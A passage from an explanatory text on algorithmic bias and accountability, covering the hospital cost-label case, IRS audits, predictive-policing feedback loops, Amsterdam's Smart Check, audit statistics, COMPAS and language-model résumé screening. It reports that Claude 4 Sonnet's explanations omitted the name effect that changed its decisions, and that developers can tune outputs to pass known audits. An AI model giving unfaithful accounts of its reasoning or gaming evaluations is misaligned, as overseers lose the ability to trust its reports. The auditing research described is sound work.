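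A label can also mislead when the records are complete. The best-known case comes from American healthcare, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

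The algorithm was trained to predict patients' medical costs. It did this well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' own biases also reduce how much care Black patients get. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

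To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for the model predicting total cost, 21.0% for the one predicting the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the one predicting the number of active chronic conditions. All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the difference.

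The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the new label, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84%.

More recent work on tax audits shows that the choice of target matters even when every label is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't know anyone's race. The figure is a range because the researchers had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS says its main programme for auditing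 these claimants looks for people who claim too much in credits.

Elzayn and colleagues tested different targets for a model that selects people to audit, using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Random selection avoids the selective labels problem because the IRS had not picked these people on suspicion. In simulations, a model designed to find overclaimed credits chose Black claimants more often than others, but when it was designed to find all underreported tax, it chose them less often. The claimants who underreported the most tax were disproportionately non-Black and tended to have business income, which they had understated so heavily that they seemed to qualify for the credit. Auditing them would cost more per case but uncover more unpaid tax.

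The IRS keeps the details of its real model confidential, so the simulation can't show exactly how much of the gap is explained by the target the agency chose. But choosing the target is a policy decision, and Congress or a court could ask officials to justify it without reading any code.

### Features that act as proxies

Suppose the city's developers notice that their model gives group A a higher risk, so they delete group membership from the data but keep each person's district. Of the 1,000 people in district X, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B. In district Y, these numbers are reversed. District X therefore has 36 recorded frauds from group A and one from group B, so the model learns a risk of 3.7% there. District Y has four from group A and nine from group B, which gives 1.3%.

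The average score for group A is now 0.9 × 3.7% + 0.1 × 1.3% = 3.46%. For group B it is 0.1 × 3.7% + 0.9 × 1.3% = 1.54%. Deleting group membership from the data has narrowed the gap from 4:1 to a little over 2:1, but most of it remains because the district is a proxy for the group. Some individuals have also changed rank. The 100 members of group B in district X used to have a score of 1% and now have 3.7%, because most of their neighbours are in group A.

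A common defence of automated decisions is that the system does not use race. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur, argued that its algorithm could not violate civil rights in the way some other systems did because it used no data on race. The hospital algorithm also excluded race, and the IRS never had data on it.

Deleting the district as well might not help much, since rent, first language and family size together could reveal nearly as much. Developers who deleted every fact that differed between groups would have little left to predict with. Correcting the label would work better in the invented example. If the files showed the true 10% for both groups, the model would learn 10% for both districts, and it would no longer matter that the district revealed someone's group. Obermeyer and colleagues achieved their 84%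 improvement by changing the label while keeping the model's other inputs the same. But where base rates really differ between groups, a proxy will carry that difference into the scores even if every label is right.

### How decisions create the next data

The following year, the city uses the model to decide where to send its inspectors. The city again has capacity for 500 checks and keeps the original ratio, with 400 in district X and 100 in district Y. Fraud is still equally common in both, so the inspectors find 40 cases in X and 10 in Y. They also investigate 333 honest people from group A and 117 from group B.

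The model now looks right to the city, because it rated X as the riskier district and 80% of the frauds turned up there. When the developers retrain it on the new cases, its estimated fraud rates become 4% for X and 1% for Y, a wider gap than before. If the city had instead divided the checks in proportion to the old scores, 370 to 130, the inspectors would have found 37 and 13 cases, and the forecast would have seemed perfect. The share of checks that find fraud is 10% in both districts, which reveals the mistake, but an official who counts only the frauds found won't see it.

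About a decade ago, Lum and Isaac examined how bias in police records could affect predictive policing by running PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for each day of 2011. Black people would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. When they fed these extra crimes back into the algorithm, it predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the areas it had already targeted.

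No police force had used the software this way. The Markup notes that the study did not involve actual predictions, and critics pointed out that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the police data against health surveys, an independent measure. The simulation is good evidence that the loop can occur, but it can't show how strong the loop was in any real city.

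Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically where such a loop ends up, using a model in which crime records are balls in an urn, red for one area and black for another. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more records therefore gets more visits, which create more chances to add to its records.

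When crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(*n*ᵣ, *n*ᵦ), where *n*ᵣ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The mean is *n*ᵣ/(*n*ᵣ + *n*ᵦ), the starting share. If the invented city began with its 40 recorded frauds in one district and 10 in the other, the first district's share of the checks would settle, on average, at 80%. A fair share would be 50%, but the district's share would not tend to move towards that, however many frauds the inspectors found.

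The result is worse when the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other. If they start with equal visits, the second area produces 11 out of every 21 new records, or 52.4%. It then gets slightly more than half the visits, which raises its share of new records again. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in their urn model, the police will visit only the second area in the long run. They also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of the police to the busier area, but the simulated police all ended up there.

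Crimes that residents report do not depend on where officers patrol. Adding them to the data weakens the feedback loop, but in the simulations it did not remove the error. Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding a share of the crimes that officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often they visit it. The invented city sends 80% of its checks to district X, so it would discard 80% of the 40 cases there and keep eight. It would discard 20% of the 10 cases in district Y and also keep eight. The data would then correctly show the districts as equally risky. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they search more aggressively in some places than in others.

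*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation of Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics to send officers where crime has been high. Over 300 simulated days, both developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the bias led to over-policing in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

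Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá that used crimes reported by victims instead of crimes found by police. The model still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report crime, so relying on victims' reports also introduces bias. *To predict and serve?* had already acknowledged that community reporting might distort police records more than patrols do.

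Other organisations can create the same loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a bank that uses a model to approve loans may later have only the approved loans to learn from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that feedback can preserve, strengthen or reduce a bias, depending on the type of loop. Developers therefore have to measure the effect in each system rather than assume that Oakland's result will apply.

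### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam knew about most of these dangers when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing. It could not reject applicants, but investigators could demand their bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on its results.

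Amsterdam's Smart Check algorithm was trained on 3,400 past investigations of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They kept 15 facts about each applicant, including the value of the applicant's assets, any previous benefit claims and the number of addresses on file.

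In 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which is one of several possible measures. By that measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

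The developers tried to correct the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts. Among people labelled worth investigating, they gave Westerners more weight and non-Westerners less. For people with the opposite label, they did the reverse. The benefit-fraud example shows a weakness of this method. If the developers there counted each of group A's 40 recorded frauds as a quarter of a case, the model would estimate a risk of about 1% for both groups, still far below the true 10%. Reweighting would add no information about the people nobody had checked.

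On the old applications, reweighting almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. When the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had not tried to correct for gender, so overcorrection for nationality is probably not the whole explanation. Lighthouse Reports could not establish the cause. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

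The city's own account is more favourable. Its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and hardly improved the chance that an investigation would find something. The journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. With so few applications, some of the reversal may also be due to chance. Still, the city could not show that the model was fair on new applications even though it had passed a bias test on old ones, which is reason enough to distrust a single test before launch.

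Correcting one bias may also have worsened another. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee fair treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that this gap grew after the reweighting. The city had not checked whether having children made a difference.

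### Comparing models with human deciders

Defenders of automated decisions reply that people are biased too, and that a model should be compared with the officials it would replace. Amsterdam made that comparison. Its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. The first version of Smart Check, trained on the city's past investigations, was biased in the opposite direction, while the corrected version erred in the same direction as the caseworkers. This is hard to explain if a model simply copies the prejudices of the people who made its data. The training cases came from a population that differed considerably from the people the model later judged, which may partly explain the result. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so their judgement affects all of these figures.

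When the city ended the pilot, it went back to a process it had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, and the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Their objection is strong, because finding bias in a model doesn't show that people would do better. A city that rejects a model for being unfair has the same reason to correct bias in its caseworkers' decisions.

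Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which software chose 20 hotspots for police patrols on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This result does not rule out bias in the software, because the analysts could have had the same bias. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software, when feedback would matter most.

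People who make the final decision can also fail to correct a biased model. In the hospital study, doctors considered patients with high scores for the programme and could use their own judgement. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and because the doctors had seen the algorithm's output, the figures don't show how they would have chosen without it. Still, the result suggests that human review does little to correct for a badly chosen label.

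Whether people or software are less biased therefore depends on the case, but they differ in how easily a forum can question them. Lum and Isaac argue that a police chief could once be expected to justify where officers went, and that software shifts this duty to a black box that looks scientific and race-neutral. But a city can run a model on thousands of old cases to look for bias, which it can't do with a caseworker. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

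## What can be proved from inputs and outputs alone

Amsterdam could test Smart Check for bias because it had both the model and the case files. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants rarely have either. To them a system is usually a black box, whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose inner workings they can't. They can still prove a fair amount with a method that predates these systems.

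In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed a method for detecting racial discrimination in housing that researchers now call the audit study. In a common version, researchers send invented résumés to real employers. The résumés show equal education and experience, but some carry the name Emily and others Lakisha, and a coin toss decides which employer gets which. If Emily gets clearly more replies, the name is the likely reason.

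Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats audits as a way for the forum in an accountability relationship to get information about the actor's conduct. A company can ignore a journalist's questions about its software, but it can't easily stop the software from processing a journalist's application.

### Five audit designs

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines provided to travel agents. Employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so the airline ranked its own flights higher, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984, regulators required the operator of every such system to disclose its ranking criteria, and the weight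 of each, to anyone who asked.

Reading an algorithm's rules directly in its code is called a code audit. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would work for modern platforms, which treat their algorithms as trade secrets. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, withholding a part that frustrates spammers, but expert programmers then disagreed in public about what the published code did. Some decided to feed data into it and watch the results.

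In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask a platform's users what they saw, or collect their search results with their consent, without interacting with the platform themselves. This breaks no rules, but people misremember, and the sample has to include enough members of every group that might be at a disadvantage. The researchers also don't control who sees what, so if poorer users get worse results, there may be many reasons.

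In a scraping audit, a script sends a platform a large number of requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to discover that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 narrow genres. Scraping works well for collecting public information, but it doesn't assign anything at random, so it is hard to establish what caused the results.

A sock puppet audit comes closest to the original résumé test. Researchers write programs that pose as users and differ only in the attribute under test. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues built sock puppet profiles, each associated with a demographic group, for *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020). The method lets researchers study sensitive matters such as poverty or HIV status without questioning the people affected. But it feeds false data into the platform, and in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues feared that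 both this and scraping would break US computer crime law. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

They preferred the crowdsourced audit, which replaces the programs with paid people or volunteers. They admitted it was absurd that a researcher could apparently hire people to do the same tests that a program could not be used for. Their legal worries concerned American researchers at that time, and an official investigator is in a stronger position. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends all five designs to regulators and adds a sixth, querying a platform through its programming interface. Urman et al. (2024) note that courts have accepted classic audit studies as legal, and that there is often no other way to document discrimination.

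### Counting the results of a résumé test

Suppose a newspaper tests software that screens job applications. It submits 400 invented résumés of similar quality, randomly giving half of them names typical of group A and the other half names typical of group B. The software passes 120 from group A (60%) and 96 from group B (48%). Group B's pass rate is 0.80 times group A's.

The résumés were not identical, so luck could have put more of the good ones in group A. To see how likely that is, the newspaper divides the gap by the amount that such gaps typically vary by chance:

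*z* = (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*ₐ + 1/*n*ᵦ)]

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two pass rates, *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of résumés, and *p* is the overall pass rate, 54%. The denominator is about 0.05, so *z* is 0.12/0.05, or about 2.4. If the software ignored group, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur less than 2% of the time. Statisticians conventionally reject chance as the explanation when *z* exceeds 1.96, the value for a gap that chance would produce 5% of the time.

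With only 50 résumés per group, the same pass rates would mean 30 passes in one group and 24 in the other. The ratio would still be 0.80, but *z* would fall to about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a fifth of the time. The newspaper would have a reason to test further, but only weak evidence for a story.

The newspaper could get stronger evidence from the original 400 applications by using matched pairs. It would write 200 résumés and submit each one twice, changing only the name. Suppose the results are as follows.

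| | B version passes | B version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A version passes** | 80 | 40 |
| **A version fails** | 16 | 64 |

The pass rates are again 60% and 48%. But in 144 of the pairs both versions had the same result, so those pairs reveal nothing about the effect of the name. In the other 56, the name changed the outcome. If neither group had an advantage, each should win about 28 of these, whereas A won 40 and B won 16. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

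*z* = (40 − 16) / √(40 + 16) ≈ 3.2

Chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 750 tests. The evidence is stronger because each résumé is compared with itself, so differences in quality between résumés don't affect the result.

A paired test shows whether a system responds to the attribute the auditor changes, but it can't reveal the effect of a proxy the auditor holds constant. In the benefit-fraud example, the model that scored people by district instead of group would pass, even though group A's average score was more than twice group B's, because changing only the group on a claimant's file would leave the score exactly the same. To detect the proxy's effect, the auditor has to compare groups of real people.

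### The four-fifths rule

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, use a ratio of 0.80 as a rule of thumb for detecting disparate impact in employment, meaning a rule's disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The newspaper's result is exactly four-fifths, which neither half of the rule covers. One more failure in group B would have lowered the ratio to 0.79.

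The four-fifths rule has exceptions. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. These exceptions matter because the ratio ignores sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early statistical critique, showed that the rule can often lead to large errors in both directions.

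If software gives every applicant a 54% chance of passing, regardless of group, and each group has 50 applicants, one group's pass rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 20% of the time. With 200 applicants in each group, this will happen less than 2% of the time. An employer with 10,000 applicants in each group might pass 60% of one and 50% of the other. The ratio is 0.83, which is above four-fifths, but *z* is about 14, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of 12 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.87 if the pass rates are 90% and 78%, but 0.40 if they are 20% and 8%.

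Significance tests avoid some of these problems, but Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, argue that the tests still share important limitations with the rule, and that courts and developers use such tests for different purposes. A court looks back at a practice and asks whether the disparity justifies closer examination. A developer may aim to pass the test while building the model. Software tuned until group B passes at 81% of group A's rate would satisfy the rule, even if it picked unsuitable people from both groups.

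The US government is now abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations, effective July 31, though the law firm NT Lakis saw only a limited practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reported that month that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The change could remove an official threshold, but the same arithmetic would still show whether a gap was likely to be chance.

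### Precision and false positives

Pass rates do not show whether the software made the right decisions. When auditors can find out what happened afterwards, they can also compare its mistakes, but there is more than one way to count them.

The inspectors in the benefit-fraud example made 400 checks in group A and 100 in group B. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are committing fraud, was 10% in both groups. But each group contains 900 honest people, and the inspectors investigated 360 of them in group A and only 90 in group B. The false positive rate, the share of honest people who are wrongly flagged, was therefore 40% in group A and 10% in group B. A city official could cite the equal precision as proof of equal treatment, but an honest member of group A has good reason to care more about the false positive rate.

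A similar disagreement made COMPAS the best-known case in the field. COMPAS, a risk score from the company Northpointe, estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that Northpointe had revealed the basics of its formula, including education and employment, but not the specific calculations.

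The reporters worked from the outputs instead. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They kept only the people the county had scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts give the following results.

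| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of those flagged who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of those not arrested again who had been flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those arrested again who had been rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

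ProPublica emphasised false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have had a higher-risk score. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It pointed to "predictive parity", meaning that a higher-risk score is about equally likely to be correct for either race. The precision figures of 63% and 59% broadly support this claim.

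Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be correct. The measures are tied together by an equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and *p* is the base rate, here the share of a group whom police arrested again. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people arrested again whom the score missed.

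The equation follows from counting people. Of the Black defendants, 1,901 were arrested again and 1,795 were not, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1,901/1,795, or 1.06. COMPAS flagged 1,369 of the 1,901 who were arrested again, so 1 − FNR is 0.72. It also flagged 805 of the 1,795 who were not, so (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for every correct one, is 805/1,369, or 0.59. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.45, the false positive rate in the table. For White defendants, 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.69 gives 0.23.

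Suppose a developer makes a new score that has a precision of 60% for both groups and misses 35% of reoffenders in each. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the equation gives false positive rates of 45% and 28%. The developer can lower the first group's rate to 28%, but only by giving up equal miss rates or equal precision. The score would then either miss 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 35% in the second, or have a precision of 71% for the first group and 60% for the second. As long as the base rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise all three measures.

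The benefit-fraud example is different because its base rates are equal. In both groups, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/9 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 9. Their product is 1, so the false positive rate equals the share of fraud the inspectors caught, 40% in group A and 10% in group B. The city could remove the whole gap by checking the same share of each group at random, so a gap in false positives cannot always be excused as a mathematical necessity.

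Some critics said that ProPublica had set its threshold too low by counting medium scores as predictions of reoffending, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a higher threshold. A more serious problem is that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in applying the cutoff date left too many reoffenders in the dataset, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the base rates and the precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were ProPublica's main evidence.

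All these figures also count arrests, and the Oakland study showed how far drug arrests can diverge from drug use. The true base rates may therefore be closer together than 51% and 39%. The equation would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but the choice it seems to force would partly result from using arrests as the label.

Which measure should count depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone above the threshold a longer penalty than everyone below it. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their White counterparts. A judge deciding how far to trust a score needs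 to know its precision, but when people lose their freedom because of a flag, equal precision does little to justify that loss to those wrongly flagged. If a flag brought help with housing or addiction, false negatives would matter more, because those people would miss out on the help.

### Language models that screen résumés

Sandvig and colleagues had to find ways around a platform's defences, but auditing a language model is much easier, since anyone with access can submit the same résumé hundreds of times under different names. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash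 and four open-source models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

In a simple setup, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates stayed below 2% in the open-source models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in one open-source model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. In the three commercial models, it reached 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

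Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing this, but a gap of similar size remained after they deleted it. Hiding names wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. When they anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group, the models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, so this test isolates race less well than one that changes a name.

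The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on a résumé when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Searches of the other models' explanations also found nothing. An employer could give a rejected candidate a sensible-sounding explanation without knowing that it left out the effect of the name. Under the EU court's ruling in CK's case, such an explanation would be a poor substitute for the principles actually applied.

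Other audits have found smaller gaps, or gaps affecting different groups. Karvonen and Marks report that An, Huang and colleagues found race and gender biases of only 1% to 2% in a large 2025 study whose prompts included job descriptions and locations. Kamruzzaman and Kim found bias against candidates with disabilities, also in 2025. Wang and colleagues found bias against men in 2024, consistent with the direction of the gender gap in Karvonen and Marks's results.

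The differences between these studies make it risky to describe language models as biased in one general direction. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, compared only two races and two genders, and used résumés from one occupation. Employers now have newer models, which may produce different results. But the effect of the prompts is a problem for any outside auditor, who rarely knows what an employer has put in its prompt. An audit using the simple setup would have cleared models that showed a substantial gap once the prompt included details about Meta.

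### Finding the cause of a disparity

Suppose the newspaper publishes its finding that the screening software passed 60% of group A and 48% of group B. Several causes could produce the same counts. The developer might have trained the model on the decisions of managers who disliked hiring from group B, or chosen a misleading label, or the employer might have written a prompt that brought out a bias the developer never saw in testing. A paired test would show that an applicant's name affected the results, but not whether the developer or the employer should explain why.

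The newspaper also lacks the files of real applicants. It knows how the software treated its invented résumés, but not how many real people lost an interview or whether they would have been good at the job. The company holds that information and has little reason to share it unless a court orders it to. Disclosure is an issue in the lawsuit against Workday, which supplies hiring software. A system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

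*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on outputs alone. It compares black-box access with three alternatives. Grey-box access reveals some of a system's internal information, such as the probability it gives each possible answer. White-box access lets auditors examine everything inside the system, including the weights, and retrain the model to see what it does. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as the system's training data, documentation and internal test results.

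Their main objection is that a system has far more possible inputs than anyone could try. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that there isn't one. The auditor's choice of questions also affects the result, as the simple résumé prompts showed. A developer who knows the test in advance can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Because an auditor sees only the combined result, they can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter around it.

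Karvonen and Marks provide an example of what access to the inside can add. As a language model reads a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for inputs that suggested a White person and for inputs that suggested a Black person, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, *u*, associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a new résumé, they shifted each list of activations, *v*, to a neutral point, *b*, halfway between the two groups:

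*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The term *v*·*u* measures how far the activations lie along the direction associated with race, so the formula replaces that value with the midpoint and leaves the rest unchanged. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The same change also reduced the gap in the college test, which is the best evidence that the models were responding to race there as well as to prestige. But the researchers could make this change only in the open-source models, because they had no access to the activations of the commercial ones.

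*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to run black-box audits. These audits provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. Auditors can also run them before a system harms anyone. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if the auditor's prompt differs from the employer's, since a few lines about Meta changed the résumé results.

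The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up queries, and the defence of black-box audits doesn't settle when auditors need more than queries. Outsiders can establish a disparity in outcomes, as ProPublica did without seeing Northpointe's formula. To explain the disparity, they may need the records around a system more than its weights. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in the hospital algorithm to its label because they knew that the algorithm predicted costs and could compare those costs with patients' illnesses. They would probably have learned much less from the weights without that knowledge.

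Developers object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets. Google, lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and suggest several safeguards. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that never lets them copy the model, or work at the company's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues still expect developers to keep access limited unless the law requires them to allow more.

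## Who can demand an answer, and what follows

Forums differ in how much access they can demand. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but a newspaper can only ask for them. The table shows what six kinds of forum can usually do, although their powers vary by country.

| Forum | What it can compel | What it can judge | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | An explanation or human review, where the law grants one | Their own case | Nothing directly, but they can complain or sue |
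| Court | Documents and testimony | Whether someone broke the law | Orders and compensation |
| Regulator | Records and answers, if its statute allows | Compliance with the laws it enforces | Fines and orders |
| Public inquiry | Documents and witnesses | Conduct within its terms of reference | Nothing directly, but it can recommend and refer |
| Auditor | Whatever access a law or contract provides | Performance against a standard | Nothing directly, but it can report |
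| Press and researchers | Little beyond public records | Anything they can find out | Bad publicity |

A dispute often passes through several of these forums, because each lacks something that another has.

### The affected person

The person a decision affects usually has the strongest reason to question it. In the EU, their main protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers fully automated decisions and led to the Uber fine.

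*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

These rights entitle the person to a review, but the organisation that made the decision carries it out. If it confirms its own result, the person has to go to a regulator or a court. The rights also don't apply if a human made the original decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, a "token review" doesn't count as a human decision, but outsiders will find it hard to tell one from a real review.

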